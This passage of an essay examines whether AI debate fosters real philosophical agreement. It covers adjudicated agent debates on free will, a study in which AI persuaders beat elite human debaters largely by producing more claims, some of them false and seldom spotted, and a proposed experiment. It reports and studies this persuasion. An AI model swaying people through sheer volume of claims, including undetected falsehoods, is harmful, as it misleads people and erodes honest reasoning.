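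Even a fixed standard could produce opposite verdicts. In two debates judged on ethics alone, the agents disputed whether moral responsibility requires free will. In one, the adjudicator sided with the Supernaturalist because its view treated people as truly making their own choices. In the other, it sided with the Empiricist, reasoning that requiring a kind of freedom nobody can prove would deny people moral standing. Kant's principles can support either verdict, so agreeing to use them would not have settled the dispute.

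The agents' positions became more refined. When the adjudicator scored logic, the Supernaturalist began with two pieces of evidence and three objections to its own view, and finished with about nine pieces of evidence and nineteen objections on average. It often dropped its claims about the soul and argued from neuroscience instead. Its average thesis strength fell from 0.53 to 0.35. This looks like what Chalmers calls sophisticated disagreement, although the agents had to make some of the changes.

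The evidence that the positions moved closer together is weaker. Giovannelli and Kent added a third agent, a Phenomenologist, who starts from what it is like to make a choice. They report that each agent's final positions then varied less from one debate to the next and lay nearer a shared region on a map of text similarity. But two texts can be similar because they discuss the same experiments, even if they draw opposite conclusions. The researchers don't report that the agents came to agree on whether free will exists. They also ran a debate on whether AI should have rights, but one debate can't establish a pattern.

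### Persuasion without an opponent

A sufficiently persuasive debater might win agreement that a better argument could not. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders over nearly 19,000 conversations. In the main studies, participants rated their support for a British policy from 0 to 100 before and after discussing it by text with a person or an AI that argued for it. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the policies, spent about eight paid hours preparing and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

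In one study, human debaters moved opinion 8.3 points more than a chat about something else did, and AI systems moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters. When 43 of the debaters returned after practising against the AI, it still moved opinion 4.1 points more than they did. In another study, people could give some or all of a £1 bonus to charity. Professional fundraisers increased the average gift by about 7 pence, and an AI increased it by 21 pence.

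The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount it can say. Its replies averaged 294 words and began almost at once, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held an AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted its persuasive effect better than the number of accurate claims did. People who read a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to think their partner had made things up.

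These results suggest how agreement could grow without anyone getting closer to the truth. Among people who initially opposed a policy, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI. Suppose a population is evenly divided on a question, everyone talks to an AI that argues for "yes", and opponents switch at this rate while supporters keep their view. Then 74 per cent are in favour, and agreement, measured by the simple version of Krippendorff's alpha, rises from 0 to 0.23. If the AI had argued for "no" with equal success, agreement would have risen by the same amount, but the majority would have favoured "no".

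The example exaggerates the long-run effect of one conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. People may also hold their views about God or free will more firmly than their views on a policy. These persuaders also faced no opponent, which makes the conversations more like consultancy than debate. The COVID-19 experiment showed that an opponent can undo much of the damage a misleading adviser would do, but that opponent had scientific papers to cite. On a philosophical question, both debaters could produce many plausible claims, and a judge swayed by quantity would favour whoever produced more. Equal word limits would help, but they can't make a judge better at telling good claims from bad ones.

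### An experiment on philosophical agreement

None of these experiments measures whether independent judges of a philosophical question agree more after debate, and for better reasons. Carro and colleagues count only one earlier debate experiment that used subjective questions, and it was their own.

The first half would be fairly easy to test. Researchers could ask several hundred people whether free will is compatible with a settled past, have them read debates separately, ask again, and compare how often pairs of people agreed before and after. Even a clear effect might look small. If 35 per cent of one side and 11 per cent of the other changed their minds, as in the experiment on unfamiliar facts, an even split would become 62 to 38, but the chance that two people agree would rise only from 50 to 53 per cent.

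It would be harder to show that people had changed their views for good reasons. Researchers could put known fallacies into some debates and check whether the judges who switched sides had noticed them. They could also have the stronger debater argue each side in turn. If judges moved towards whichever side the stronger debater argued, the cause would be persuasive skill. If they moved towards the same answer either way, the arguments would be a more likely cause, though a bias the judges shared could have the same effect. To reduce that possibility, the researchers would need to recruit judges from different philosophical and religious traditions and check whether all the groups moved in the same direction.
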